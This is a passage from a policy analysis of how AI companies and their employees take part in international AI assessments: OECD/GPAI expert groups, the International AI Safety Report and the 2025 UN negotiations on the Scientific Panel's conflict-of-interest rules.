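Barry O'Brien is a government and regulatory affairs executive at IBM and chairs the AI steering group of Business at OECD, according to his OECD speaker profile. He helped draft the 2019 AI Principles, co-chaired an OECD working group on trustworthy AI for two years, and was nominated to represent business on GPAI's Steering Group for 2025. A 2025 OECD report on AI incidents lists him among the individual contributors with "IBM" after his name, while it acknowledges two others as representatives of Business at OECD.

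This is neither hidden nor improper, and he surely knows the OECD's work better than most newcomers. But a reader of the incidents report cannot tell whether he was giving his own judgement, IBM's position or the view of business in general. The WHO avoids this confusion by separating spokespersons from experts.

### Who leads the groups

Co-chairs have more influence than ordinary participants. They help the secretariat set a group's direction, decide whether to accept nominees, run the meetings and renew participants' places each year. The terms call for a balance between government, the private sector and civil society among co-chairs, so the OECD deliberately includes company employees.

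The OECD (2024) lists the leaders of the futures group in its summary of a June 2024 meeting. Its web pages list the leaders of the incidents group and the risk and accountability group.

| Group | Co-chairs employed by companies | Other co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI futures | Francesca Rossi, IBM | Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley; Michael Schönstein, German Federal Chancellery |
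| Risk and accountability | Nozha Boujemaa, IKEA | Sebastian Hallensleben, VDE (a German engineering association); Andrea Renda, Centre for European Policy Studies |
| Incidents | None | Irina Orssich, European Commission; Elham Tabassi and Mark Latonero, US National Institute of Standards and Technology; Marko Grobelnik, Jožef Stefan Institute |

Rossi was the only one of the ten who worked for a business that builds and sells AI. IKEA mainly uses it, so its interests can differ from those of its AI suppliers. For example, if a rule makes developers liable for faulty systems, IBM may have to pay compensation and IKEA may receive it. Boujemaa had moved to Decathlon, a sports retailer, by the time the incidents report appeared in 2025.

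The futures group had 54 experts when it started, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), and more than 65 a year later. According to the OECD's introduction of the group, its co-chairs wrote that they had looked for a range of countries, professions and "positions on current debates in the AI community". Russell has warned for years that advanced AI could escape human control, so the group did not simply share the outlook of a large technology company.

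The OECD also publishes short profiles of participants, which give a person's employer, groups and "stakeholder type" but no financial interests. The stakeholder type can be misleading. For example, the OECD lists a former participant from the Partnership on AI under civil society. The Partnership is a non-profit, but Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016. A count based on stakeholder types would treat her as a counterweight to those companies, and she may well have been one, but her stakeholder type is not evidence of that.

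### A conflict rule that lets members send a substitute

The terms have one paragraph on conflicts of interest. Participants must act objectively and avoid conflicts, including the appearance of one. They must immediately report any conflict that arises to the secretariat and co-chairs, who deal with it case by case. The Advisory Body's terms contained nothing on conflicts of interest.

The paragraph is weak in practice, though. A participant with a conflict has "the option to recuse" herself from the discussion, so recusal appears to be voluntary. She may instead appoint a temporary replacement. But if a proposal would affect IBM's products and the engineer from IBM sends a colleague from IBM, the conflict remains. A replacement helps only when the conflict is personal, for example when the engineer owns shares and her replacement does not.

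Participants do not have to submit even a confidential declaration of interests, so the secretariat learns of a conflict only if somebody raises it. In the futures group, that could mean raising it with a co-chair who works for IBM, although two other co-chairs and the secretariat would also hear of it. Such a weak rule is odd for the OECD, whose own guidelines for public officials treat registering an interest as only a first step.

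Collecting forms from more than 500 people would take staff time, but the European Medicines Agency does this for many more, and the OECD could begin with the co-chairs, who number a few dozen at most. The case for collecting the forms is strongest in the groups whose work sets out how companies should behave. A defender of the current arrangement could object that the groups are unofficial, that the experts are unpaid volunteers and that governments check the results.

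The confidentiality rules are better because they bar participants from using the discussions or drafts for any purpose outside the groups. This addresses the risk that a company learns of a coming standard before its competitors do, although employees will still remember what they heard when they return to work.

### What government approval changes

A report goes through six steps under the merger terms:

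1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on it.
4. The secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary approves the text by consensus and declassifies it.
6. The OECD publishes it with its own logo and GPAI's.

Governments can remove text that the OECD and Global Partnership on AI experts have agreed on, whereas the members of the UN's Advisory Body approved their own report. An expert group reaches full consensus when nobody speaks against the text, but the co-chairs can settle for "rough consensus", which requires at least half the participants plus one. If the group doesn't reach rough consensus, the secretariat may describe the disagreement in neutral terms. A few company employees therefore cannot block a text at the expert stage, though a single government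 can block it at the final stage.

Government approval is a safeguard against an expert group that has come to favour companies, but it works better on conclusions that officials notice and care about than on omissions. If the experts never propose that a report cover, say, access to companies' unpublished test results, delegates see an outline without that subject and have to think of it themselves. They get the documents three weeks before a meeting. Some ministries have specialists who would spot the gap, but others may have only one official covering all of AI.

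Business can also comment more than once, first through its employees in an expert group, then through its representative on the Steering Group, and again as an observer in the Plenary. Trade unions and civil society have the same right, but they rarely have as many staff to use it. A company that loses at all these stages can still lobby a national government to withhold consent.

Approval also changes how readers see the text. The profiles of individual experts carry a disclaimer that the opinions in them do not necessarily reflect the views of the OECD, GPAI or their members. An approved report has the backing of governments, so any suggestion that remains in it, whether from a company employee or a privacy campaigner, carries official weight that it would never have had under the company's or campaigner's own name.

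Experts can publish without the Plenary's approval under a separate "affiliated" brand. Governments have three weeks to comment on the proposal, the partnership's budget does not pay for the work, and the logo must look different from the official one. The expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo now run such projects, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Company experts could have more control over these projects, and readers who overlook the different logo could mistake the results for official advice.

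### What the futures group discussed and recommended

The futures group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The group's June 2024 summary therefore shows the range of opinion but not whether views differed by employer.

Rossi of IBM presented the group's first year. Its members had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and were cutting each list to ten for a report. She also presented the co-chairs' and secretariat's proposals for the second year, which included work on risk thresholds, autonomous AI agents and disagreements about whether people could lose control of advanced systems.

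Several participants criticized large companies. One said that big technology firms often drive talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, to attract funding. Some wanted more work on the concentration of computing power in a few hands. Others pointed out that rules tend to focus on AI developers and largely miss the firms that rent out computing power, which could perhaps cut off suspicious customers, much as a bank suspends an account after a suspicious payment. Another proposed a wider survey of experts focused on universities and civil society, because governments already consult the private sector regularly.

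The OECD's final report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, kept some points that could be costly for AI companies. Its ten priority risks include concentration of power, and its ten policy priorities include clearer liability rules and "red lines" for AI. A group that an IBM employee had steered towards her company's interests would probably not have chosen that list, but the priorities are broad enough for IBM to accept most of them. Clearer liability rules can reduce a company's legal uncertainty as well as increase what it owes, and a red line doesn't constrain a company if it forbids only what the company had no intention of doing. How the group narrowed 66 options to ten would be better evidence of her influence, especially if the members had voted by name.

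The group has also contributed to other international work. Its November 2024 agenda included the Safety Report (OECD, 2025), and the OECD has a nominee on that report's Expert Advisory Panel.

### A form for reporting AI incidents

The incidents group helped to produce *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out a standard list of facts to record when an AI system causes harm, so that countries can compare cases. Its three drafters worked for the OECD. The group reviewed versions of the text at four meetings in 2024. The officials' working party discussed it in June, GPAI's Plenary discussed it in November, and GPAI approved it in writing on 13 December.

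The report names 44 people, from governments and from the expert group, who contributed comments. By employer they divide roughly as follows.

| Employer | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Governments and public authorities, including the European Commission | 21 |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 |
| Civil society organisations | 6 |
| Standards, engineering and testing bodies | 3 |
| Large companies (IBM, Microsoft, Decathlon) | 3 |
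| Smaller AI firms and initiatives | 3 |
| Independent | 1 |

Two of the 44 contributors, from IBM and Microsoft, clearly worked for businesses that build and sell AI. That is about 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent on the UN's Advisory Body. Counting Decathlon and all three smaller organisations would raise the share to 14 per cent. Six contributors worked for the United States government. These figures cover only people who commented on one report, and a single detailed set of comments from Microsoft could have changed that report more than ten short ones from elsewhere.

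The OECD's definition of an AI incident is fairly wide. It covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, including injuries, damage to property or the environment, and breaches of intellectual property law. A company whose products may cause incidents would generally prefer a narrower definition and few compulsory questions, and developers facing lawsuits over the books and images they used for training are unlikely to have welcomed the inclusion of intellectual property. The OECD also plans to let outsiders submit cases to its public incidents monitor, which had previously relied on news reports.

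The drafters began with 88 possible items from four existing databases and frameworks and kept 29 for the list of questions, of which seven are mandatory. They kept items that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added others that they considered essential. The first rule leaves little room for lobbying, but deciding what is essential takes judgement, so comments from companies or anyone else could have had more influence there.

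The form leaves out the questions about causes and safeguards that a regulator might put to people with "privileged access". Perset and colleagues suggest that countries may want additional guidelines for those questions. A form that anyone can fill in should not demand facts that only the developer knows, though the omission also spares developers some awkward questions. The list of contributors does not show who proposed or opposed any item. On the published evidence, far more people from governments than from companies were involved, and companies would not have written this definition for themselves.

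The risk and accountability group worked on guidance that applies to companies more directly. It explains how businesses should look for, prevent and remedy harm from their AI systems, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. Two sets of government officials oversaw the project, one for AI and one for responsible business conduct. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes the expert group as having over 100 "representatives", which is another sign that the OECD does not treat all its experts as independent. Companies can help identify which checks are practical in a large organisation, but they also have an interest in defining the checks they already do as sufficient.

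### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies had a larger part in the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 agreed this voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies applied it. Under the framework, developers fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD says this is meant to encourage transparency and accountability and to make companies' safety measures easier to compare.

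Large AI developers helped design the questionnaire that they would later answer, and tested it in a pilot in 2024. When the OECD launched the final version in February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that had promised to complete it.

There are good reasons to pilot the questionnaire with company employees. The people who run the tests are the quickest to notice when a question about testing assumes a procedure that no company uses, which would make the answers useless. A pilot also shows whether two companies understand a question in the same way. If they don't, their answers can't be compared. Since the framework is voluntary, a questionnaire that companies hated would have received few replies.

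The last reason is also the main cause for concern, because a company that can refuse to take part has bargaining power over the questions even if nobody mentions it. The OECD had to balance how much the questions would reveal against how many companies would answer them, and it could only learn how a company would respond to a harder version by trying it. In the pilot, a request to make a question "clearer" might have removed an ambiguity or an embarrassing detail. To tell which, outsiders would need to compare the pilot questions with the final ones and read the companies' comments on each change.

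The OECD has treated the framework as a success that needs wider use. In September 2025 it published a 37-page analysis of the responses. Ministers at the GPAI Council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 listed more participation and better "accessibility, usability and scope" among their priorities for the framework, according to GPAI (2026). At the summit there, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the framework was being adapted for smaller firms, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*.

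Easier questions and more respondents would help a policymaker learn what companies generally do, but would do little to show whether a particular company's answers are true, because each company describes its own practices and chooses whether to take part. The ministers' list includes no plan for outside checks of the answers. Such checks would protect better against self-serving reports than keeping companies out of the design, since a developer that helped write a question would still have to show that its answer was true.

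## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report excludes company employees from its writing team, though their employers are asked to comment on drafts, whereas at the OECD company employees help to produce reports and governments check them. The British government commissioned the safety report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, as chair. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates in late 2025. These publications summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them, but do not recommend policies.

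### Who decides what

The UK government set out the division of labour in its principles and procedures of February 2024:

- The chair decides the scope, the membership of the writing team and the final wording.
- The writing team drafts the text, with guidance from senior advisers whom the chair also appoints.
- The Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts and should meet at least twice per report. Governments nominate its members, so the chair cannot choose them.
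- The secretariat helps to recruit writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It sits in the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, with some staff at Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded.

The plan does not mention company reviewers, whom Bengio added after the interim report.

When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus before he decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Nobody votes, so a company that wants a sentence changed has to persuade Bengio or his writers. The drawback is that much depends on Bengio's judgement.

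At least one panel member has used the right to dissent. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Readers can learn more about disagreement from these notes than from the Advisory Body's "majority consensus". Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. Perhaps nobody on the panel objected strongly, or the objectors preferred not to go on record.

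The rules formally covered only the first two publications and called for a review before any more. The UK government web page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one update up to July 2025, a new list of panel members. It is therefore unclear which rules applied to the 2026 edition, although the team seems to have worked in much the same way.

### Companies as reviewers

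In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that he had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was not complete, because three of the people governments had nominated to the panel worked for companies. Bengio also gave reasons for including companies, which had driven most of the recent progress in AI and whose research on risks the report already cited. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

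Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both, and OpenAI joined in 2026. The 2026 reviewers also included smaller firms, the consultancy Deloitte, and the South Korean companies Naver and LG AI Research. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed only the 2025 edition, and no other large Chinese developer replaced it in 2026.

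According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and "representatives from industry and civil society organisations". The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate.

The International AI Safety Report calls the company employees who commented on it "representatives", which makes clear that they spoke for their employers. The UN, by contrast, insists that its advisers serve in a personal capacity. The report's acknowledgements list the companies that sent comments, including Microsoft, but don't name the employees. The 2026 edition also thanks about 70 "informal reviewers" by name, without giving their employers. One of them is James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the UN's Advisory Body. Readers who don't recognise his name cannot tell that Google had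 a second route to the writers.

The British government has understated companies' influence on the text. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that industry leaders had given valuable input and that the writers had included feedback "where needed". If the writers accepted a company's correction, the company influenced the content. The government presumably meant that no company could dictate it. Bengio (2025) was more candid in the report's foreword, where he thanked the industry and civil society reviewers for making the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been".

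Outsiders cannot check what the companies asked for. Neither edition includes the comments or the writers' replies, and the government's page for the 2025 edition has only the report and translations of its summary. When the UK government announced the principles, it said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire them, but the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

Suppose Meta objected to a passage about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Readers of the finished report might not be able to tell whether the writers had corrected a factual error or softened a warning that was inconvenient for Meta, which releases such models.

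Unlike the OECD's terms, the principles contain no confidentiality rule, so a company that reviews a draft can prepare its answer to any criticism before the text is public.

### Who the contributors work for

Both editions list an affiliation for every writer and senior adviser. The figures below exclude the chair, and the grouping of writers is approximate.

| Contributors | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
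|---|---|---|
| Writers at universities and research institutes | 20 | 18 |
| Writers at think tanks, non-profits and similar groups | 9 | 12 |
| Writers at a government agency | 0 | 1 |
| Independent writers | 1 | 2 |
| Writers at large AI developers | 0 | 0 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Civil society reviewers | 19 | 30 |
| Company reviewers | 14 | 18 |

None of the senior advisers has a current company affiliation either. Two joined companies after contributing to the first edition: Pascale Fung went to Meta and Olubayo Adekanmbi to EqualyzAI. Both advised on the report before taking their new jobs, according to the notes on their affiliations. The notes give no dates, so they do not show whether either adviser was already discussing the job while working on the report.

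The civil society column for 2026 includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which would fit better among the companies. It also includes five organisations that each employed one of the writers (SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute). These five could influence the draft through their employees as well as by reviewing it. None of the companies that reviewed the draft had an employee on the writing team.

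### A government's nominee who works for Sony

Three of the 33 panel members in the 2025 edition worked for companies. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, the managing director of LobsterTel, and the Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix. About 20 of the other members worked for governments or other public bodies, and ten worked for universities or research centres.

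Of the three companies, only Sony clearly builds or sells AI, because the contributor lists do not describe the other two. The interim report listed López Portillo under a different company, Q Element. He had either changed jobs or held more than one, and the lists do not show what interest he had in either firm. He and Kitano remained on the panel for the 2026 edition, but Ligot did not.

The principles describe panel members as the "nominated representatives" of their countries. According to the July 2025 list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, members are also expected to promote the findings at home. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's experts. Under the principles, Kitano represented Japan. But Landi's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (2024) introduced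 him to newspaper readers as an industry expert, and that year he also sat on the UN's Advisory Body in a personal capacity.

The role of a company employee who holds a government's seat is less clear than that of a company reviewer. The principles do not settle whether Japan's government may instruct Kitano, whether he may discuss a draft with colleagues at Sony, or what he should do when a passage affects Sony's business. Japan may have checked his interests before nominating him, but the principles do not require governments to do so.

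Kitano could do little damage even if he wanted to, because he is one of more than thirty commentators and has no vote. Sony's interests also differ from those of OpenAI or Google. Sony owns a large music business, so on copyright it may side with the people who complain that AI developers used their work without permission.

The panel's role has become smaller over time. In the interim report, Bengio thanked its members for helping to shape the scope. Since *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), each publication has carried a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy. This makes it easier for governments to stay involved, because their nominees' names do not commit them to anything, but it also means that neither Sony nor Japan can be held to the text.

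The United States left the panel. Its nominee for the 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and in July 2025 it was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of nominating countries as 29, down from 30 a year earlier, and Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers therefore received formal comments from the main American developers but none from a nominee of the government that could regulate those companies.

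### Principle 7

The seventh paragraph of the 2024 principles requires reports to be transparent about their sources and "the interests of those contributing to outputs". That is more than the Advisory Body's terms of reference required. But the principles do not define "interest", provide a form, name anyone to review declarations or require people with conflicts to step aside.

Neither full edition has a section for declarations of interests, and the contributor lists in the October and November 2025 updates include no declarations. Contributors may have made confidential declarations to the secretariat, but readers could not see them. All four publications name contributors' employers or institutions, which is useful but covers only the most obvious interest. A professor who had founded an AI start-up, or whose laboratory ran on free computing power from Google, would appear under her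 university. Two writers in 2026, one of them a lead writer, are listed simply as "Independent", so readers cannot tell who else, if anyone, pays them.

The report has therefore not met its own principle with respect to contributors' interests. Fixing this would not take much work, since the 2026 edition had only 57 writers and senior advisers.

Even the lists of reviewers may be incomplete. The Australian government's page *Second key update* (2025) names the company Harmony Intelligence among the Australian contributors, but the acknowledgements in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) name only individuals. The Australian page may describe the wider project, since Harmony Intelligence reviewed both full editions.

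The report has better upheld the other half of the principle, which concerns sources. Its reference lists mark "industry-affiliated" work with an asterisk, so readers can see when a claim about a model's safety rests on the developer's own document. In the 2026 edition, the asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors belong to such companies.

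The marking misses some company involvement, however. Google researchers wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper behind most modern language models, and OpenAI researchers wrote the 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. Both papers meet the definition, but neither has an asterisk in the 2026 list. The team may have marked mainly company documents and unreviewed papers, although the definition makes no exception for work in journals or conference proceedings. The definition also excludes a paper with two company authors out of five, and university research that a company paid for.

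### Evidence that comes from the companies

Even with those gaps, 45 of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition have an asterisk. Many of these describe particular AI models, for which the developer is the natural source, so the proportion is probably lower in later chapters. But the report also relies on companies for evidence about safety.

The *Second Key Update*, for example, used figures from AI developers to report on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate of these attacks had fallen, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. The update also relied on developers for the information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened their safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

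All three companies also reviewed the 2026 edition. A company can thus supply a test result, see how the writers interpret it and suggest a different interpretation, while outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. Critics of the UN's Scientific Panel later made a similar complaint about evidence from developers.

The best argument for including these results is that governments would know less without them. The results also don't always flatter the companies. They include a failure rate of about half and a developer's admission that it cannot exclude a biological risk, which is more credible than an assurance of safety. The International AI Safety Report also states that developers reported the figures. This helps careful readers, but it cannot correct for tests that a company ran and never published.

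*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made the opposite criticism of the interim report, that it used only published sources and had no way to take in companies' confidential data. The two criticisms are compatible, since a report that can use only published evidence depends on what companies decide to publish.

### The British government as host

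The British government chose the chair and owns the copyright. It also provides most of the secretariat, and in 2026 nine of the fourteen staff worked at its AI Security Institute. The government has a nominee on the panel as well, who in 2025 came from the ministry that published the report.

Pouget and colleagues objected that Britain had set the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government said the chair and the panel had agreed to the procedures. Both may be true, because Britain announced the panel and the procedures on the same day, which left the panel little chance to rewrite them.

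Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the institute needs good relations with those companies to test their models. A secretariat that collects comments and coordinates edits has many small chances to make a passage less awkward for a company or a minister. Bengio says the government agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". In the 2026 edition, he and his colleagues wrote that the writing team had "full discretion" over the content. There is no public evidence that officials changed a conclusion, but readers cannot verify these assurances without a public record of the edits officials coordinated.

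### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. None of these topics has its own section in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In 2024, Bengio had promised more coverage of the environment and the global divide.

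The report's narrower scope may be a good place to start looking for company influence, because copyright claims, energy use and market power are immediate problems for large AI companies. When Bengio and colleagues explained the change, they listed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but did not mention market concentration. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", without naming the people consulted.

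The remaining subjects are still uncomfortable for the companies. A finding that a model could help make a biological weapon is more likely to lead to compulsory tests and delayed releases than a chapter on privacy. Some companies also had reasons to want the copyright section kept. Shutterstock, which licenses images, reviewed the 2025 edition but not the next one.

Bengio said he made the change because careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, as it is for the newest systems, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's Scientific Panel. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as a co-chair of that panel. The second reason holds only if the panel covers the missing subjects in comparable depth. The published explanation is plausible, and nothing on record shows that companies asked for the cuts, but a list of those consulted would have made the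 suspicion that they did easier to dismiss.

### One view of AI risk?

Seoighe's complaint about the negative tone points to a broader criticism, that the report's writers mostly share one view of how dangerous AI is. The choice of contributors gives this criticism some support. Bengio's co-authors on the 2023 paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" included Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the 2025 edition, and four of its senior advisers: Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. By 2026 more of the writers came from think tanks and non-profits, several of which work mainly on large-scale risks from AI.

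In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, his post about the interim version, Bengio described the senior advisers as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". That description has some support. Arvind Narayanan, an adviser to both editions, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer on both, are well-known sceptics of predictions that AI will soon escape human control. The interim report's conclusion included very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, and acknowledged that experts disagree on how likely the worst are. A government-commissioned report on risks will also sound gloomier than one on AI in general.

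In the IPCC's terms, this is a question of bias. A chair can reduce bias by appointing people who disagree with him. Bengio has done so to some extent, but he also decides which of them writes each part and settles the wording.

He also has an interest, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer forms of AI and could find it easier to raise money if governments worry more about the current ones. Principle 7 applies to him as much as to anyone from a company. The lists of contributors have named LawZero beside his university since October 2025, but a declaration would also state what he does there and whether it pays him.

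A gloomy report is not necessarily bad for the largest developers, because they can afford strict testing more easily than small competitors can. A report's tone, whether alarmed or reassuring, is therefore poor evidence of whether companies influenced it.

### Proposals for a permanent home

Pouget and colleagues drew their proposals from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. One colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, was already writing for the Safety Report, and another, Scott Singer, joined the writers of the 2026 edition.

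The paper argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to every government, so it proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, modeled on the IPCC's, with governments closely involved. Independent academics would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might approve the list of questions for this second report, but the academics would control the text. It would continue Bengio's work, with long-term funding and a permanent international host.

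Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts. They used "independence" to mean the ability to learn from governments and companies without being captured by either, and "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
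| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, did best on independence. But its funding often comes project by project, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it would have enough leverage in dealing with companies. A safety institute has closer contact with developers and more technical staff, but it answers to a government. No host scored well on everything, and Pouget and colleagues suggested keeping the British arrangement until a successor was ready. When the 2026 edition appeared, the secretariat was still in the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

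Pouget and colleagues' most useful idea for gathering evidence from companies was a trusted intermediary. Companies would give it test results, usage figures and reports of harm, and it would remove commercial secrets, combine the data and pass the results to scientists. The report's writers could then use more than what companies choose to publish, without giving any company a seat. A company could still withhold its worst results from the intermediary or present them selectively. Pouget and colleagues recognised that conflicts of interest might bias what companies shared, and pointed to reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that disclose data as ways to get accurate information.

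## The UN negotiations of 2025 over disclosure by Scientific Panel members

All 193 UN member states could take part in writing the rules for the Scientific Panel, whereas one government wrote those for the Safety Report. The member states negotiated from January to August 2025 and agreed on a four-page resolution. It lets company employees join the panel but allows no employer more than two of the forty seats. It requires every candidate to disclose conflicts of interest but has no procedure for dealing with disclosed conflicts.

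States had decided in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create the panel. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks on its rules. They collected governments' proposals and issued successive drafts, so the drafts show what changed but not which country asked for each change.

### The first disclosure clause

The ambassadors first summarised the opening consultations in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper described the members as independent experts, chosen partly for their impartiality in a process overseen by a selection committee. It did not mention declarations of interest.

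The first full text, or zero draft, followed on 19 March. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes a panel with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to oversee all the panel's reports, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to them.

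Candidates for either committee had to disclose any financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but members did not have to disclose new ones. A member who founded an AI company during her term, as Nazneen Rajani seems to have done while on the Advisory Body, would not have had to report it.

### What companies, campaigners and researchers wanted

Business groups did not object to disclosure. The ICC welcomed the disclosure clause, and CCIA (2025), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, left it unchanged when editing the zero draft line by line. This is not very surprising, since a company scientist's employer is on her CV anyway, and a declaration is a much smaller burden than exclusion. However, both sets of comments concern the zero draft and do not show what companies later told governments in private.

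The two associations cared more about seats and the panel's task. CCIA called it "essential" for the panel to include "representatives from industry", and added "multistakeholder" to the description of both committees. But it kept the words "serving in their personal capacity", so it apparently wanted members to represent industry while speaking only for themselves. The UN had wanted the same contradictory combination from the Advisory Body.

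Both associations asked for a panel that summarises existing research, and the ICC questioned the meaning of "model biases", which the zero draft required the panel to identify. The final resolution gives the panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and omits model biases. The Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries that negotiates with China, had wanted the panel to be able to commission studies as well, particularly where research on developing countries was missing.

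Business therefore got what it wanted on this point. It may not have needed to lobby for it, because the IPCC also summarises research, and a panel of volunteers with an annual deadline has little time to do more. But without its own tests, the panel has to rely on what developers publish, as the Safety Report does.

Seven civil society organisations and three individuals responded to the zero draft on 4 April in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They liked the disclosure clause but found the draft as a whole too vague. They asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". Their only concrete proposal on conflicts of interest was that members should keep disclosing interests after their appointment.

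They worried more about governments than about companies. They feared that the elected Advisory Committee would "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, and argued that experts would have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that was not independent. They did not ask the UN to publish declarations, make members with conflicts of interest step aside or cap the number of company employees, requests that would have been useful in April, when the text was still open.

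The most detailed plan for company employees came from Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The three researchers, all with posts at the University of Oxford, proposed different rules for different parts of the panel:

- Nobody with current ties to industry or government could sit on the Expert Committee, which would draft the annual report. The ban covered employees and well-paid consultants but not former employees.
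- Each of four working groups, with 15 to 20 experts apiece, could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society.
- An industry council, with members from large developers and smaller firms, would meet the Expert Committee at least three times a year and comment on its draft. If its members agreed unanimously, it could add footnotes to the final report.

This was a sensible way to get companies' knowledge without giving their employees control of the main text. Its weakness was that the working groups would agree on their reports by consensus, so one company employee could hold up a report on her employer's products. Morse and colleagues wanted reports to include every credible position, which would have given her less reason to do so. The ban on government ties could also have excluded scientists at state research institutes, who are among the leading experts in some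 countries.

States did not take up the ban on industry ties. The resolution excludes no company employee from any part of the panel's work.

### From "encourages" to "requires"

The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two committees into a single panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee would choose the panel's members. States would elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. A new Plenary on AI, under the General Assembly, would discuss the panel's work twice a year.

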